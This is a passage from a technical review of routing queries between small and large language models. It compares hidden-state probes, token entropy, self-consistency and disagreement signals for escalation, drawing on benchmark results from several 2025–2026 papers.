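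The probe for G uses the hidden state at the last prompt token, so it needs only the prefill. The probe for D uses the average hidden state over the small model's written answer, so it can run only after the model has answered. The experiments are therefore only partial evidence for prediction before generation.

Three of the tests use single questions with known answers:

- MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems. The small model was Phi-3.5-mini and the larger one GPT-4o-mini.
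- Spider asks for database queries in the language SQL. The models were Qwen3-1.7B and OmniSQL-7B.
- AceCode asks for programs. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B.

The table gives the whole system's accuracy when the small model writes one answer per query and the system escalates 20% of queries. The correctness probe, trained with correct answers, predicts whether the small model's answer is right. Token entropy measures how widely the small model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The oracle ranks queries by their true gain.

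| How the system chose queries | MATH-500 | Spider | AceCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 0.380 | 0.499 | 0.447 |
| At random (upper estimate) | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Token entropy | 0.468 | 0.562 | 0.504 |
| Correctness probe | 0.460 | 0.601 | 0.501 |
| Disagreement D | 0.464 | 0.605 | 0.518 |
| Corrected disagreement D − G | 0.513 | 0.608 | 0.519 |
| Oracle | 0.578 | 0.698 | 0.646 |

The row for random escalation is a calculation from the paper's other figures, because Noorani and colleagues do not report the larger models' own accuracy. The larger model alone cannot beat the oracle's best result, because the oracle escalates every query where this helps, and escalating the rest can't raise accuracy further. The oracle's best results are about 0.79 on MATH-500, 0.82 on Spider and 0.71 on AceCode. For MATH-500, random escalation of 20% of queries therefore gives at most 0.8 × 0.380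 + 0.2 × 0.79 = 0.46.

On MATH-500, token entropy, the correctness probe and plain disagreement are all within a point of random choice. Corrected disagreement is about five points better than random choice and closes at least 44% of the gap between random choice and the oracle. It closes at least 33% of that gap on Spider and at least 13% on AceCode.

At this budget, the correction adds 4.9 points on MATH-500 but only 0.3 on Spider and 0.1 on AceCode. Subtracting G changes the ranking only if the larger model's self-disagreement varies from query to query, and it may vary little on Spider and AceCode.

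On MATH-500, plain disagreement does worst at the top of its ranking. With 5% of queries escalated, it reaches 0.397, compared with up to 0.400 for random choice and 0.419 for the corrected score. With 50% escalated, it reaches 0.631, clearly above random choice's maximum of 0.585. This pattern would make sense if disagreement is highest on questions where the larger model is itself uncertain, as in the example of the five equally likely answers.

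The correctness probe fails for a related reason. Although it was trained with correct answers, it predicts only where the small model is wrong, and the larger model may be wrong there too. Noorani and colleagues also made this comparison without probes, estimating the true probabilities from a very large number of samples. At budgets up to 40%, both forms of disagreement were better guides than the small model's true chance of being right. At much larger budgets, the chance of being right was a slightly better guide, because using it avoids replacing right answers with wrong ones.

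Sampling more answers from the small model narrows the differences. With eight samples per problem on MATH-500, a majority vote raises the small model's accuracy from 0.380 to 0.467 before any escalation, which is about the same gain as sending a fifth of the queries to the larger model at random. At 20% escalation, corrected disagreement reaches 0.575 and self-consistency 0.568. At 50%, self-consistency is ahead, 0.694 to 0.686. On AceCode, where it is harder to tell whether two programs are equivalent, self-consistency with eight samples reaches only 0.494 at 20% escalation, slightly below the upper estimate for random choice.

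### Escalating single actions

Two further tests involve software agents, which complete a task through a series of actions. At each step, the system decides whether to carry out the small model's proposed action or get one from the larger model. There is often no agreed way to judge whether a single step is correct, so labels based on whether the models disagree are especially useful here.

In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the small model was Qwen3-8B. A model trained specifically for WebShop by reinforcement learning took the place of the larger model. The table shows the share of 200 tasks that the agent completed.

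| How the system chose actions | 20% escalated | 40% escalated | 60% escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16.0% | 20.0% | 50.5% |
| Token entropy | 4.0% | 15.0% | 40.5% |
| Self-consistency | 4.5% | 14.5% | 41.0% |
| Disagreement D | 6.5% | 26.0% | 71.5% |
| Corrected disagreement D − G | 21.0% | 46.0% | 76.5% |

Token entropy and self-consistency are worse than random choice at every budget, and so is plain disagreement at 20%. A shopper can often take any of several sensible next steps, so the stronger model probably disagrees with itself at many points where help is unnecessary. The correction removes those points. Corrected disagreement completes only ten more tasks than random choice at 20%, which could be chance, but more than twice as many at 40%. At 60%, plain disagreement completes fewer tasks than corrected disagreement but has a higher average task score, 0.880 against 0.828.

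The other agent test, BFCL Multi-Turn, measures whether a model calls software functions correctly over several turns. Qwen3-8B escalated to GPT-5-mini, and the difference between corrected and plain disagreement was not statistically significant. Noorani and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5-mini's own poor performance on the tasks. With only 40 test tasks, the experiment was also unlikely to detect a small difference.

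The 4.9-point gain on MATH-500 is the most relevant of these results for prediction from the prefill. It comes entirely from subtracting G, which the probe estimates before the small model has written anything. So the small model's prefill contains some usable information about how consistently a different, larger model will answer. None of the experiments had both probes read the prefill.

Such a version would face the same limit as ConsRoute's network, which has neither answer as input. If the larger model answers 12 with probability 0.9 and 15 with probability 0.1, the score is 0.72 when the small model writes 15 and 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08 when it writes 12. If the small model is equally likely to write either, a predictor that uses only the prefill can at best output the average, 0.32, for both.

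### How often are the models right when they agree?

An operator may want to use agreement for routing and also as a sign that an answer is correct, for example to decide which answers a person should check. Mistakes that the models share matter a great deal for this second use, even though escalation could not have fixed them.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how often a unanimous answer is right. Four large models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each answered every question once, without seeing the others' work. The last column gives the accuracy of the most common answer over all questions.

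| Benchmark | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answer right | Most common answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.5% | 98.5% | 97.3% |
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 99.5% | 95.6% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 53.4% | 92.5% | 73.4% |
| GPQA | 13.1% | 76.9% | 36.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 48.0% | 70.2% | 45.8% |

Agreement raises the odds of a right answer on every benchmark, but it comes close to guaranteeing one only in mathematics. The question format also matters. MMLU-Pro offers ten options, and models that answer incorrectly often pick the same one. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of its questions, compared with 0.4% on MATH-500. No threshold on agreement can catch these errors, because the models already agree completely. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which models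 that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Liu also examined the six GPQA questions on which all four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Two of the answers were right and differed from the reference only in wording. On the other four questions, the models shared a convention or an assumption. For example, on one chemistry question they all gave an energy per mole where the reference gave the same quantity per gram.

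Those four models are all large. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* includes a test with models of 270 million to 8 billion parameters. A second model answers the same question, and a simple comparison shows whether the two answers match. The test measures how well a match predicts that the first model's answer is correct. Because the signal is only yes or no, its AUROC is the average of the share of right answers that the second model repeats and the share of wrong answers that it contradicts.

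Over pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five points, agreement predicted correctness with a mean AUROC of 0.898 on GSM8K, 0.789 on TriviaQA and 0.756 on MMLU. Individual pairs varied widely. For Llama-1B on GSM8K, agreement with Qwen-7B, which solved 90% of the problems, had an AUROC of 0.985. For Gemma-270M on MMLU, agreement with Llama-1B, which was right on only 43% of questions, had an AUROC of 0.612. So agreement is a good sign of correctness when the second model is strong and wrong answers seldom coincide. A flawless yes-or-no predictor of agreement would have these same AUROCs as a predictor of correctness, so it would still be far from perfect on MMLU.

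The same paper also tests a measure that takes less compute, the probability that the second model assigns to the first one's answer. On MMLU, this does almost as well as actually comparing the two models' answers, with an AUROC of 0.749, but on GSM8K it falls to 0.623. It can fail when the two models have similar knowledge. On TriviaQA questions that came with a supporting text, where Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B differed in accuracy by one point, the probability that Qwen-7B assigned to Mistral-7B's answers had an AUROC of 0.421, worse than guessing.

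A system can also use actual agreement between models to route problems. In another of Liu's tests, two of the four large models answered every problem, and the other two ran only when the first pair disagreed. This gave the same accuracy as always running all four. The pair disagreed on 11% of MATH-500 problems, for an average of 2.2 model calls per problem, but on 70% of GPQA problems. The system must still run a second model on every query, which an agreement predictor is meant to avoid.

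### Predicting the gain from the prompt alone

*RouteLMT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts the escalation gain instead of agreement, before the small model has written anything. The task is machine translation, where quality is a matter of degree, so the gain is the difference between two quality scores rather than two probabilities. The small translator has 0.6 billion parameters and the larger one has 8 billion.

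Both models translated each training sentence, and an automatic metric (XCOMET-XXL) scored each translation from 0 to 100 against a human reference. The label is the larger model's score minus the small model's. A linear layer learns to predict this difference from the small model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which contains the sentence and the target language. Unlike ConsRoute's labels, which also include similarity, these measure only the gain in score.

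Luo and colleagues trained this predictor together with LoRA, a set of small weight matrices added to the translator. The hidden states themselves adapted to the task, so the predictor is not quite a probe. LoRA also changes the keys and values in the cache, so an operator who wants translations from the original model would have to switch LoRA off and run prefill again.

The main test covers translation between English and Chinese and between English and Russian, in both directions. The system sends 30% of sentences to the larger model, and the table shows how much this improved their translations on average.

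| How the system chose sentences | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| At random | 5.83 |
| Longest first | 9.35 |
| Separate text encoder, trained on the gain | 11.02 |
| Small translator, trained on its own quality | 11.77 |
| Small translator, trained on the gain | 12.13 |
| True quality of the small model's translation | 16.73 |
| True gain | 19.48 |

Using only the prompt, the predictor achieves 46% of the improvement that a perfect ranking would give over random choice. It also beats a separate encoder trained on the same labels, which suggests that the small translator's hidden states contain useful information beyond what another model can learn from the sentence. But the two models also differ in architecture and earlier training, which may explain part of the gap.

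A router with perfect knowledge would do 2.75 points better using the gain than using the small model's quality. With actual predictions the advantage shrinks to 0.36 points, because predictions of both quantities are still rough. Predicting either one better would help far more than choosing between them.

The predictor still did much better than random choice on medical and colloquial text, which the training data did not cover. Its average gain was 8.41 on medical text, against 4.32 for random choice, and 8.87 on colloquial text, against 4.86. In both cases it closed about 39% of the gap to a perfect ranking, down from 46%. On colloquial text, training on the small model's quality worked slightly better than training on the gain.

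The predictor did not learn to avoid sentences on which the larger model does worse than the small one. Of the sentences it escalated, 8.2% scored at least five points worse, compared with 7.1% when sentences were chosen at random. In one headline about "WA's jails", the small model left the abbreviation unchanged, while the larger one wrongly expanded it to Western Australia. Little about such a sentence indicates beforehand that the larger model will get it wrong.

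Luo and colleagues tried to reduce these losses by adding a check on the small model's quality. When the check predicted quality from the prompt, the rate of severe losses stayed at 8.2%. When a scorer instead judged the small model's finished translation, the rate fell to 5.7% and the average gain rose to 16.73 points. This gain exactly matches the one from ranking by the translation's true quality, so the scorer probably had access to the human reference, which a deployed system would not have.

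## How much can be read before the first token, and what does waiting for the answer add?

An agreement predictor estimates whether two models' answers will match before either answer exists. The larger model's answer is still unknown after the small model replies, so waiting for the reply can only add information about the small model's answer, which prefill already partly determines.

If the small model always takes the most likely token, the prompt fully determines its answer. But computing that answer can take hundreds of decoding passes, and a probe must predict the outcome from one hidden state. If the model samples its tokens, the prompt determines only the probability of each answer, which limits even a perfect predictor. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right on half of all questions and a 30% chance on the rest. A predictor that outputs exactly these chances has an AUROC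 of only 0.70, because it can't predict how the sampling will turn out on each attempt. With chances of 90% and 10%, the limit rises to 0.90.

### Predicting which option the model will choose

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, tested whether a probe can predict the answer itself. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer multiple-choice questions by writing an explanation and then naming an option. They trained a linear probe on the last prompt token, at layer 18 of 32, to predict that option, whether or not it was correct. The probe beat chance on all eight datasets. It predicted 88% of the model's choices on ARC, a set of school science questions, but did much worse on medical and broad-knowledge exams.

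When the probe is confident, the system returns the predicted option and skips the explanation. Over 27 text-classification datasets, this cut computation by 65% on average. Accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points and rose slightly on average, apparently because the probe's mistakes tended to be on questions the model would have got wrong anyway.

To decide when the probe is confident enough, Ashok and May draw on conformal prediction, which guarantees a limit on a classifier's error rate. The method gives each validation query a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the true label. With 99 validation queries and an allowed error rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th-lowest score. For a new query, the method keeps every label whose score is at or below the cutoff. If the new query comes from the same pool as the other 99, its true label's score is equally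 likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so the kept labels include the true one at least 90% of the time.

The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the validation queries together with the new ones does not change their joint distribution. Traffic that drifts towards new topics violates this condition.

This guarantee does not fully cover Ashok and May's rule. The theorem counts all queries, including those for which no label passes the cutoff. Their rule counts only confident predictions and uses the lowest cutoff at which at least 90% of them were right on the validation queries. The accuracy of confident predictions can therefore fall below 90% on new queries. On one dataset, the probe's confident predictions of whether the model would follow a required JSON format were right only 84% of the time.

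In the first version of the paper, probes trained to predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong did little better than guessing. Ashok and May suggested that a probe can find only what the hidden states contain, and that recognising a wrong answer takes knowledge the model lacks.

Later results contradict the general claim. Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, predicted from the prompt alone whether a model would answer correctly on several sets of knowledge questions. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, report AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.83 on multiple-choice questions for an unmodified model with 4 billion parameters. But their AUROCs for medical exams are all below 0.65, so the early claim was only slightly too pessimistic for such questions.

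### Mathematics, programming and longer reasoning

Correctness is easier to predict in mathematics and programming. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes in these two areas with two baselines that use only the wording of the question. One counts the words, and the other, TF-IDF, records which words occur and gives rare ones more weight. For MATH, the probes and baselines predict whether the model's single most likely answer was right. For the programming set LiveCodeBench, they predict whether at least one of five attempts passed. The table gives AUROCs.

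| Task | Model | Probe | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The probes score about 0.07 higher than TF-IDF on MATH. On programming tasks they score at most 0.06 higher, and for the DeepSeek model TF-IDF does slightly better, so the high scores on these tasks come largely from their wording.

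Prefill tends to be less informative when the model then reasons at length. Between the lowest and highest of GPT-OSS-20B's three reasoning levels, the probe's average AUROC on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This average exaggerates the effect because it gives the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025 the same weight as the 5,000 test problems of MATH. At the highest level the model missed only two AIME problems, so the AUROC there (0.375) depends entirely on how the probe ranked those two. The AUROC did not fall on MATH, but it fell from 0.77 to 0.68 on GSM8K and from 0.79 to 0.69 on nearly 3,000 problems from the American school competition AMC.

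The AMC problems come with difficulty scores based on students' results. Probes on GPT-OSS-20B predicted these scores equally well at every reasoning level, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.84. For the model's own success rate, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40. (Part of this fall may be an artefact. At the highest level the model solves about 84% of the problems, and with only five samples per problem, many success rates are probably tied at 1.)

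As reasoning lengthened, difficulty for the model also became less like difficulty for students. The correlation between the probe's predictions of model success and the students' scores weakened from about 0.65 to 0.45. The model still wrote more on problems that students find hard, but it solved more of them. At every level, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the students' scores did.

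Lugoloobi and colleagues then used such probes to choose among five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and GPT-OSS-20B at each of its three levels. For each problem, the router picks the option with the highest p − λc, where p is the predicted chance of success, c is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Each option's answer is the majority vote over five samples. The table gives accuracy and the total cost of the test.

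| System | MATH | AIME 2025 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7%, $3.28 | 10.0%, $0.04 | 94.5%, $0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 91.4%, $11.78 | 83.3%, $0.49 | 93.3%, $0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | 92.0%, $40.00 | 93.3%, $1.74 | 94.4%, $2.14 |
| Router using probes | 92.1%, $12.56 | 93.3%, $1.13 | 94.5%, $0.47 |
| Perfect choice | 95.7%, $6.44 | 93.3%, $0.55 | 97.8%, $0.42 |

The saving of up to 70% reported in the abstract compares the router on MATH with the highest reasoning level. Using the medium level for every problem costs slightly less than the router and loses only 0.7 points of accuracy, so most of the saving doesn't require prediction. On GSM8K, the router is no better than using Qwen2.5-Math-7B for every problem. On AIME 2025, it saves about a third of the cost, but that result comes from just 30 problems.

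A simpler test on MATH is closer to escalation. The system kept Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answer if its predicted chance of success was high enough, and otherwise used GPT-OSS-20B at the medium level. This was as accurate as always using GPT-OSS-20B and cost 17% less.

### Before and after the answer

The HARISSA study by Alkiek and colleagues offers the most direct evidence on what waiting adds, because it tested probes on the same model before and after it answered. One probe uses the prefill state (the hidden state at the last prompt token), and the other uses the answer state (the hidden state at the last token of the finished answer). Both predict whether the answer is correct, not whether it agrees with a larger model's.

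The system is for places such as clinics, where data may have to stay on local machines, so it passes hopeless queries to a person rather than a cloud model. In the first test, Qwen3.5-4B either answers directly, with a short explanation, or reasons at length first. On the medical exam MedQA, a direct answer averages 565 tokens and a reasoned one 4,723.

The researchers trained LoRA weights to make both states more predictive of correctness, then fitted logistic probes. The table gives AUROCs for the original model and the trained one. The "text only" column gives results for ModernBERT, a separate classifier trained on the question's text. MedMCQA is another medical exam, and BBH is a set of general reasoning puzzles.

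| Task and mode | Text only | Prefill, original | Prefill, trained | Answer, original | Answer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, direct | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| MedQA, reasoned | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| MedMCQA, direct | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| MedMCQA, reasoned | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| BBH, direct | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
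| BBH, reasoned | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

On the medical exams, the prefill probes are only modestly better than guessing. On BBH they do much better, but so does the classifier that uses only the text. Some BBH puzzles involve tracking three, five or seven shuffled objects, and the number of objects alone is a good indication of how hard the puzzle is. Medical questions contain fewer such clues, since much depends on whether the model has learned a particular fact.

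The answer state can be more informative than the prefill state for three reasons. First, Qwen3.5-4B sampled its answers in these tests, so the same prefill state can precede a right or a wrong answer. Second, the model may drop a negative or misread a lab value partway through an explanation, and the prefill state can't reflect a mistake that hasn't happened yet. Third, the model processes its own answer as text. A wrong diagnosis may fit badly with the symptoms in the question, and the model's state can reflect that mismatch only after the diagnosis is written.

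This extra information does not automatically reach the last token. For the original model on BBH, the answer state is only about 0.02 better than the prefill state. With LoRA training, the gap grows to 0.15 for direct answers. The model's replies end with the closing marks of a data format, such as a bracket, and ordinary training probably does little to make the hidden state there reflect whether the answer was right. An operator who waits for the answer but leaves the model unchanged may therefore gain little.

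### Routing with each signal

HARISSA tries the ways of answering in order of cost. It skips any way that the prefill probe gives too low a chance of success. Otherwise, it generates an answer and keeps it if the answer probe's score is high enough, or tries the next way if not. If the last answer also scores too low, the query goes to a person. The researchers set the thresholds on separate data by weighing wrong answers against delay.

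With the 4-billion-parameter model alone, reasoning on every MedQA question gets 86.2% right and takes 81.0 seconds per question. HARISSA gets 85.7% right in 33.0 seconds per question by reasoning on only 29% of them. The prefill probe contributes nothing to this result because the best skip threshold was zero on all three tasks, so the system always wrote the direct answer first and then judged it. A version that relied on the prefill probe alone got 85.2% right and took 55.1 seconds per question.

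In a second test, Alkiek and colleagues used four sizes of Qwen3.5, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, all answering directly. They also built two routers. The prefill router uses the smallest model whose predicted chance of success passes a threshold. The answer router has all four models answer and returns the answer with the highest score. The table gives accuracy in per cent, then average time per query in seconds.

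| System | MedQA (%) | MedMCQA (%) | BBH (%) | MedQA (s) | MedMCQA (s) | BBH (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B alone | 78.8 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| 9B alone | 83.3 | 70.1 | 87.3 | 20.5 | 14.9 | 9.8 |
| 27B alone | 88.4 | 74.7 | 93.3 | 29.9 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| Prefill router | 77.3 | 59.3 | 88.4 | 10.1 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| HARISSA, both probes | 81.8 | 60.2 | 91.3 | 11.6 | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Answer router | 89.7 | 73.6 | 94.4 | 66.0 | 49.7 | 36.6 |

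On MedQA, the prefill router is slower and less accurate than using the 4B model for everything. On BBH, where its probes have AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.83, it is faster and more accurate than the 9B model. So a prefill probe needs a fairly strong signal to improve on a well-chosen fixed model.

The answer router gains about one point over the 27B model on two tasks and loses one on the third, and it takes roughly twice as long. A perfect choice among the four answers would reach 95.3% on MedQA, so better answers were available. Alkiek and colleagues explain that each probe estimates correctness within one model size, and comparing these estimates does not reliably identify the better model. Choosing the highest of four uncertain scores also favours scores that happen to be too high. Alkiek and colleagues conclude that improving on the 27B model would take a probe that compares sizes directly,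 which is close to predicting escalation gain.

At a similar speed on MedQA, the full HARISSA system is 12 points more accurate than two earlier cascades that always start with the 2B model. But the 2B model gets only 46% of the questions right, and HARISSA returns that model's answer on just 9% of queries. On BBH, the 2B model is slower and less accurate than the 4B model, and HARISSA never returns the 2B model's answer. Much of the benefit of skipping may therefore come from avoiding a poor model altogether rather than from judging individual queries.

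### One token per reasoning step

A system can also make its choice repeatedly during a long answer. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GlimpRouter*, divide the reasoning into steps at blank lines and choose a model for each step. Before a step begins, the small model (Qwen3-4B) computes the probability p of every possible next token, and the system calculates the entropy

H = −Σ p log p.

If the entropy is below a threshold, meaning that a few tokens hold most of the probability, the small model writes the step. Otherwise the larger model writes it, which happens for about 20 to 30% of steps. The larger model always writes the final answer. For the first step, the entropy comes from the prefill alone, since the probabilities are available before the model picks a token.

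Zeng and colleagues also measured something close to agreement. They had both models continue from the same text and compared the results by shared word sequences and by embeddings. Both similarities fell steadily as the entropy rose. This supports the idea that a small model's initial uncertainty indicates where a larger model would write something else, though similar wording in one step is not the same as an equivalent final answer.

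On AIME 2025, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as the larger model, the system solved 51.7% of problems in an average of 163 seconds. The larger model alone solved 46.7% in 220 seconds, and choosing a model at random for each step gave 48.3% in 147 seconds. These are averages over four runs of 30 problems, so the system solved only six more attempts out of 120 than the larger model did. Across five benchmarks, the system beat random choice by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points.

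In this setting, waiting made the signal worse. When the system let the small model finish each step and averaged the entropy over all the step's tokens, accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped to 46.7% and the time rose to 178 seconds. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since a step contains only a few real decisions and the many predictable words dominate the average.

### Several complete answers

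At the other extreme, *Routing Without Training* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CARGO, a system that has the small model answer each query several times, with a different system prompt each time. The model always picks the most likely token, so the variation comes from the prompts. CARGO measures the share of answers that match the most common one. The paper calls this agreement, but it is a form of self-consistency because only one model is involved.

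To save time, CARGO stops sampling once it has estimated this share precisely enough. It starts from a Beta(α, β) distribution over the true share, which becomes Beta(α + c, β + k − c) after k answers, of which c match the most common one. If α and β are both 1, five matching answers out of five put the share between 0.61 and 0.99 with 90% probability. Three out of five give a wider range, 0.27 to 0.85, so CARGO keeps sampling for longer. A short calibration run then adjusts the routing rule until it escalates the desired fraction of queries.

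CARGO scored 87.3% on a version of MATH with Qwen2.5-3B as the small model, DeepSeek-R1 as the larger one and 30% of queries escalated. Random escalation scored 74.1%, and a text classifier trained as a router scored 80.8%. On the science questions of ARC, CARGO scored 79.4%, random escalation 73.3% and the classifier 75.1%. When CARGO does not escalate a query, it returns the most common of the small model's answers, so part of its lead may come from voting. The experiments do not include a probe on hidden states.

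Lugoloobi and colleagues made that kind of comparison for correctness. As an alternative to the probes, they had all five options answer each MATH problem five times and chose the most self-consistent option. This reached 92.4% accuracy and cost $77.88, while the probes reached 92.1% and cost $12.56.

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Semantic entropy probes (2024), an earlier method, aim to estimate it from a hidden state without repeated sampling for each new query. Researchers sample answers only for the training queries, then train the probe to predict their semantic entropy. The probe takes little compute to run, but it estimates the model's self-consistency rather than whether its answer is correct or agrees with larger models.

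### When does a weaker early signal win?

The answer depends mostly on how long the small model takes to write, compared with the larger one. The timings that Alkiek and colleagues measured on MedQA allow a worked example:

- The prompt has 225 tokens. The 4B model takes 0.08 seconds for prefill and 9.68 seconds to write 565 tokens.
- The 27B model takes 29.9 seconds for its own prefill and 599 tokens.
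- The system escalates 30% of queries.

If it decides after prefill, the average time per query is

0.08 + 0.7 × 9.68 + 0.3 × 29.9 = 15.8 seconds.

If it decides after the small model has answered, the average is

0.08 + 9.68 + 0.3 × 29.9 = 18.7 seconds.

In those 18.7 seconds, the early system could escalate 44% of queries instead of 30%, so its signal can be less selective. Suppose that escalating a query chosen by the late signal raises the chance of a right answer by 20 percentage points on average. The late system then gains 0.30 × 20 = 6.0 points of accuracy. The early system matches this if its escalated queries gain 13.5 points on average. An average of 15 points would give it a total gain of 6.7, and an average of 12 would give it 5.3. Queries escalated at random gain 9.6 points on average, which is the difference in accuracy between the two models.

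For the same average time, a system that decides before the small model answers can escalate L / (L − s) times as many queries as one that waits for the answer, where s is the time the small model spends writing and L is the larger model's total time. The formula also applies when the slower option is the same model reasoning for longer.

| First option → costlier option | s | L | L / (L − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
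| 2B → 4B | 5.7 s | 9.8 s | 2.4 |
| 4B → 27B | 9.7 s | 29.9 s | 1.5 |
| 4B, direct → 4B, reasoned | 9.7 s | 81.0 s | 1.1 |

These ratios are consistent with Alkiek and colleagues' thresholds. Skipping the 2B model on a weak prediction was worthwhile when there were several model sizes. With one model and two modes, a direct answer added little to the compute needed for reasoning, so the more accurate late probe was clearly better.

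Short answers are also a reason to wait, because deciding early would save less than 0.03 seconds per query if both models wrote only five tokens. Repeated sampling is slow when answers are long. Three direct answers from the 4B model, written one after another, take about 29 seconds, as long as one answer from the 27B model.

Pricing can also change the result. If the larger model is a paid cloud service and the small one runs on the user's phone, the operator pays only for escalated queries. The late signal is then cheaper for a given accuracy if it is better at choosing which queries to escalate. Deciding early saves the user time and battery power, but it doesn't save the operator money.

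## Why would a small model's hidden states say anything about a larger model?

The small model has never seen the larger model's answer. If its hidden states help predict that answer, the two models must have something in common, or the predictor must have learned about the larger model from its training labels.

The same questions may be hard for both models. Almost any model does better on two-digit sums than on olympiad problems, so a hidden state that reflects difficulty helps predict whether either model will answer correctly. The models may also be related. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, and similar training could have taught them the same errors. Finally, the probe may learn which topics the larger model is good at. If the larger model answered most of the chemistry questions in the training data correctly, the probe can predict a correct answer just by recognising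 a new question as chemistry.

The small and large models don't have to belong to the same family. ConsRoute also worked with models from three developers, and a probe on Phi-3.5-mini's prefill gave useful estimates of GPT-4o-mini's self-disagreement.

### Reading one model to predict another

Varshney and colleagues at NVIDIA ran the most direct test. They use hidden states from one open model (the reader) to predict whether each of several other models (the targets) will answer correctly. The targets can be closed commercial models, because training the predictor requires only a record of which questions they got right.

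The researchers consider only the upper half of the reader's layers. They compared the last prompt token with an average over all tokens, and their main comparisons of readers use the last token. Principal component analysis then finds the directions in which the hidden states vary most and keeps the leading ones (100 in these comparisons), which leaves far fewer weights to train. To choose a layer, they compute

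J = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀).

Here μ₁ is the average hidden state over questions the target got right, and μ₀ is the average over those it got wrong. The terms tr Σ₁ and tr Σ₀ measure how widely each group scatters around its own average. J is large when the two averages are far apart relative to this scatter.

The choice of layer mattered little. Across 18 combinations of a reader and a set of targets, the layer with the highest J had an average AUROC only 0.001 to 0.017 higher than that of the last layer. ConsRoute may therefore have lost little by relying on the last layer.

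There are three ways to pair readers with targets: assign a fixed reader to each target, use one reader for all of them, or pick the reader that scores best for each. In two of the three sets of targets, Qwen3.5-122B was the best reader for every target, so the last option is the same as using one reader.

A single network then takes the reduced hidden states and outputs each target's probability of success. Training it on all targets together keeps the probabilities on a comparable scale, unlike those from HARISSA's separate probes for each model size. The router weighs each target's probability against its cost, as Lugoloobi and colleagues' router does.

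Varshney and colleagues tested the router on three sets of targets: 11 large models, 20 small ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a mixed set of nine that includes Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and open models as small as 20 billion parameters. The oracle in the table picks a model that answers correctly whenever the set contains one. The embedding router is the best of several routers that use only a vector representing the question's text. The cost saving is relative to always using the most expensive model in the set.

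| | Large | Small | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 65.4% | 71.2% | 82.2% |
| Oracle | 89.3% | 92.0% | 89.4% |
| Router's gain over the best model (points) | 10.9 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Share of the gap to the oracle closed | 45.6% | 20.4% | 17.3% |
| Share closed by the best embedding router | 34.8% | 13.3% | 15.4% |
| Cost saved | 74.3% | 64.2% | 29.3% |

The 74.3% saving depends on what the router is compared with. When the router ignored cost and always chose the model most likely to be right, it saved 51% compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate single model in the large set.

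No predictor could close the whole gap, because the oracle also benefits from lucky guesses. If nine models guessed at random on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 61% of the time.

The mixed set is the closest to escalation, since it contains both cheap and expensive models. On 52.5% of its questions, all nine models answered correctly, which left little to gain from routing. At their most accurate settings, the prefill router and the strongest embedding router differed by only 0.09 points, well within the margin of error. The prefill router's advantage on this set was that it reached a given accuracy at lower cost.

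### What the reader contributes

Hidden states predicted a target model's correctness with an average AUROC of 0.856 for the large models, 0.826 for the small ones and 0.882 for the mixed set, compared with 0.804, 0.760 and 0.807 for the strongest embedding router. They therefore add predictive information beyond an embedding of the question's text, at least when the model they come from is good for this purpose.

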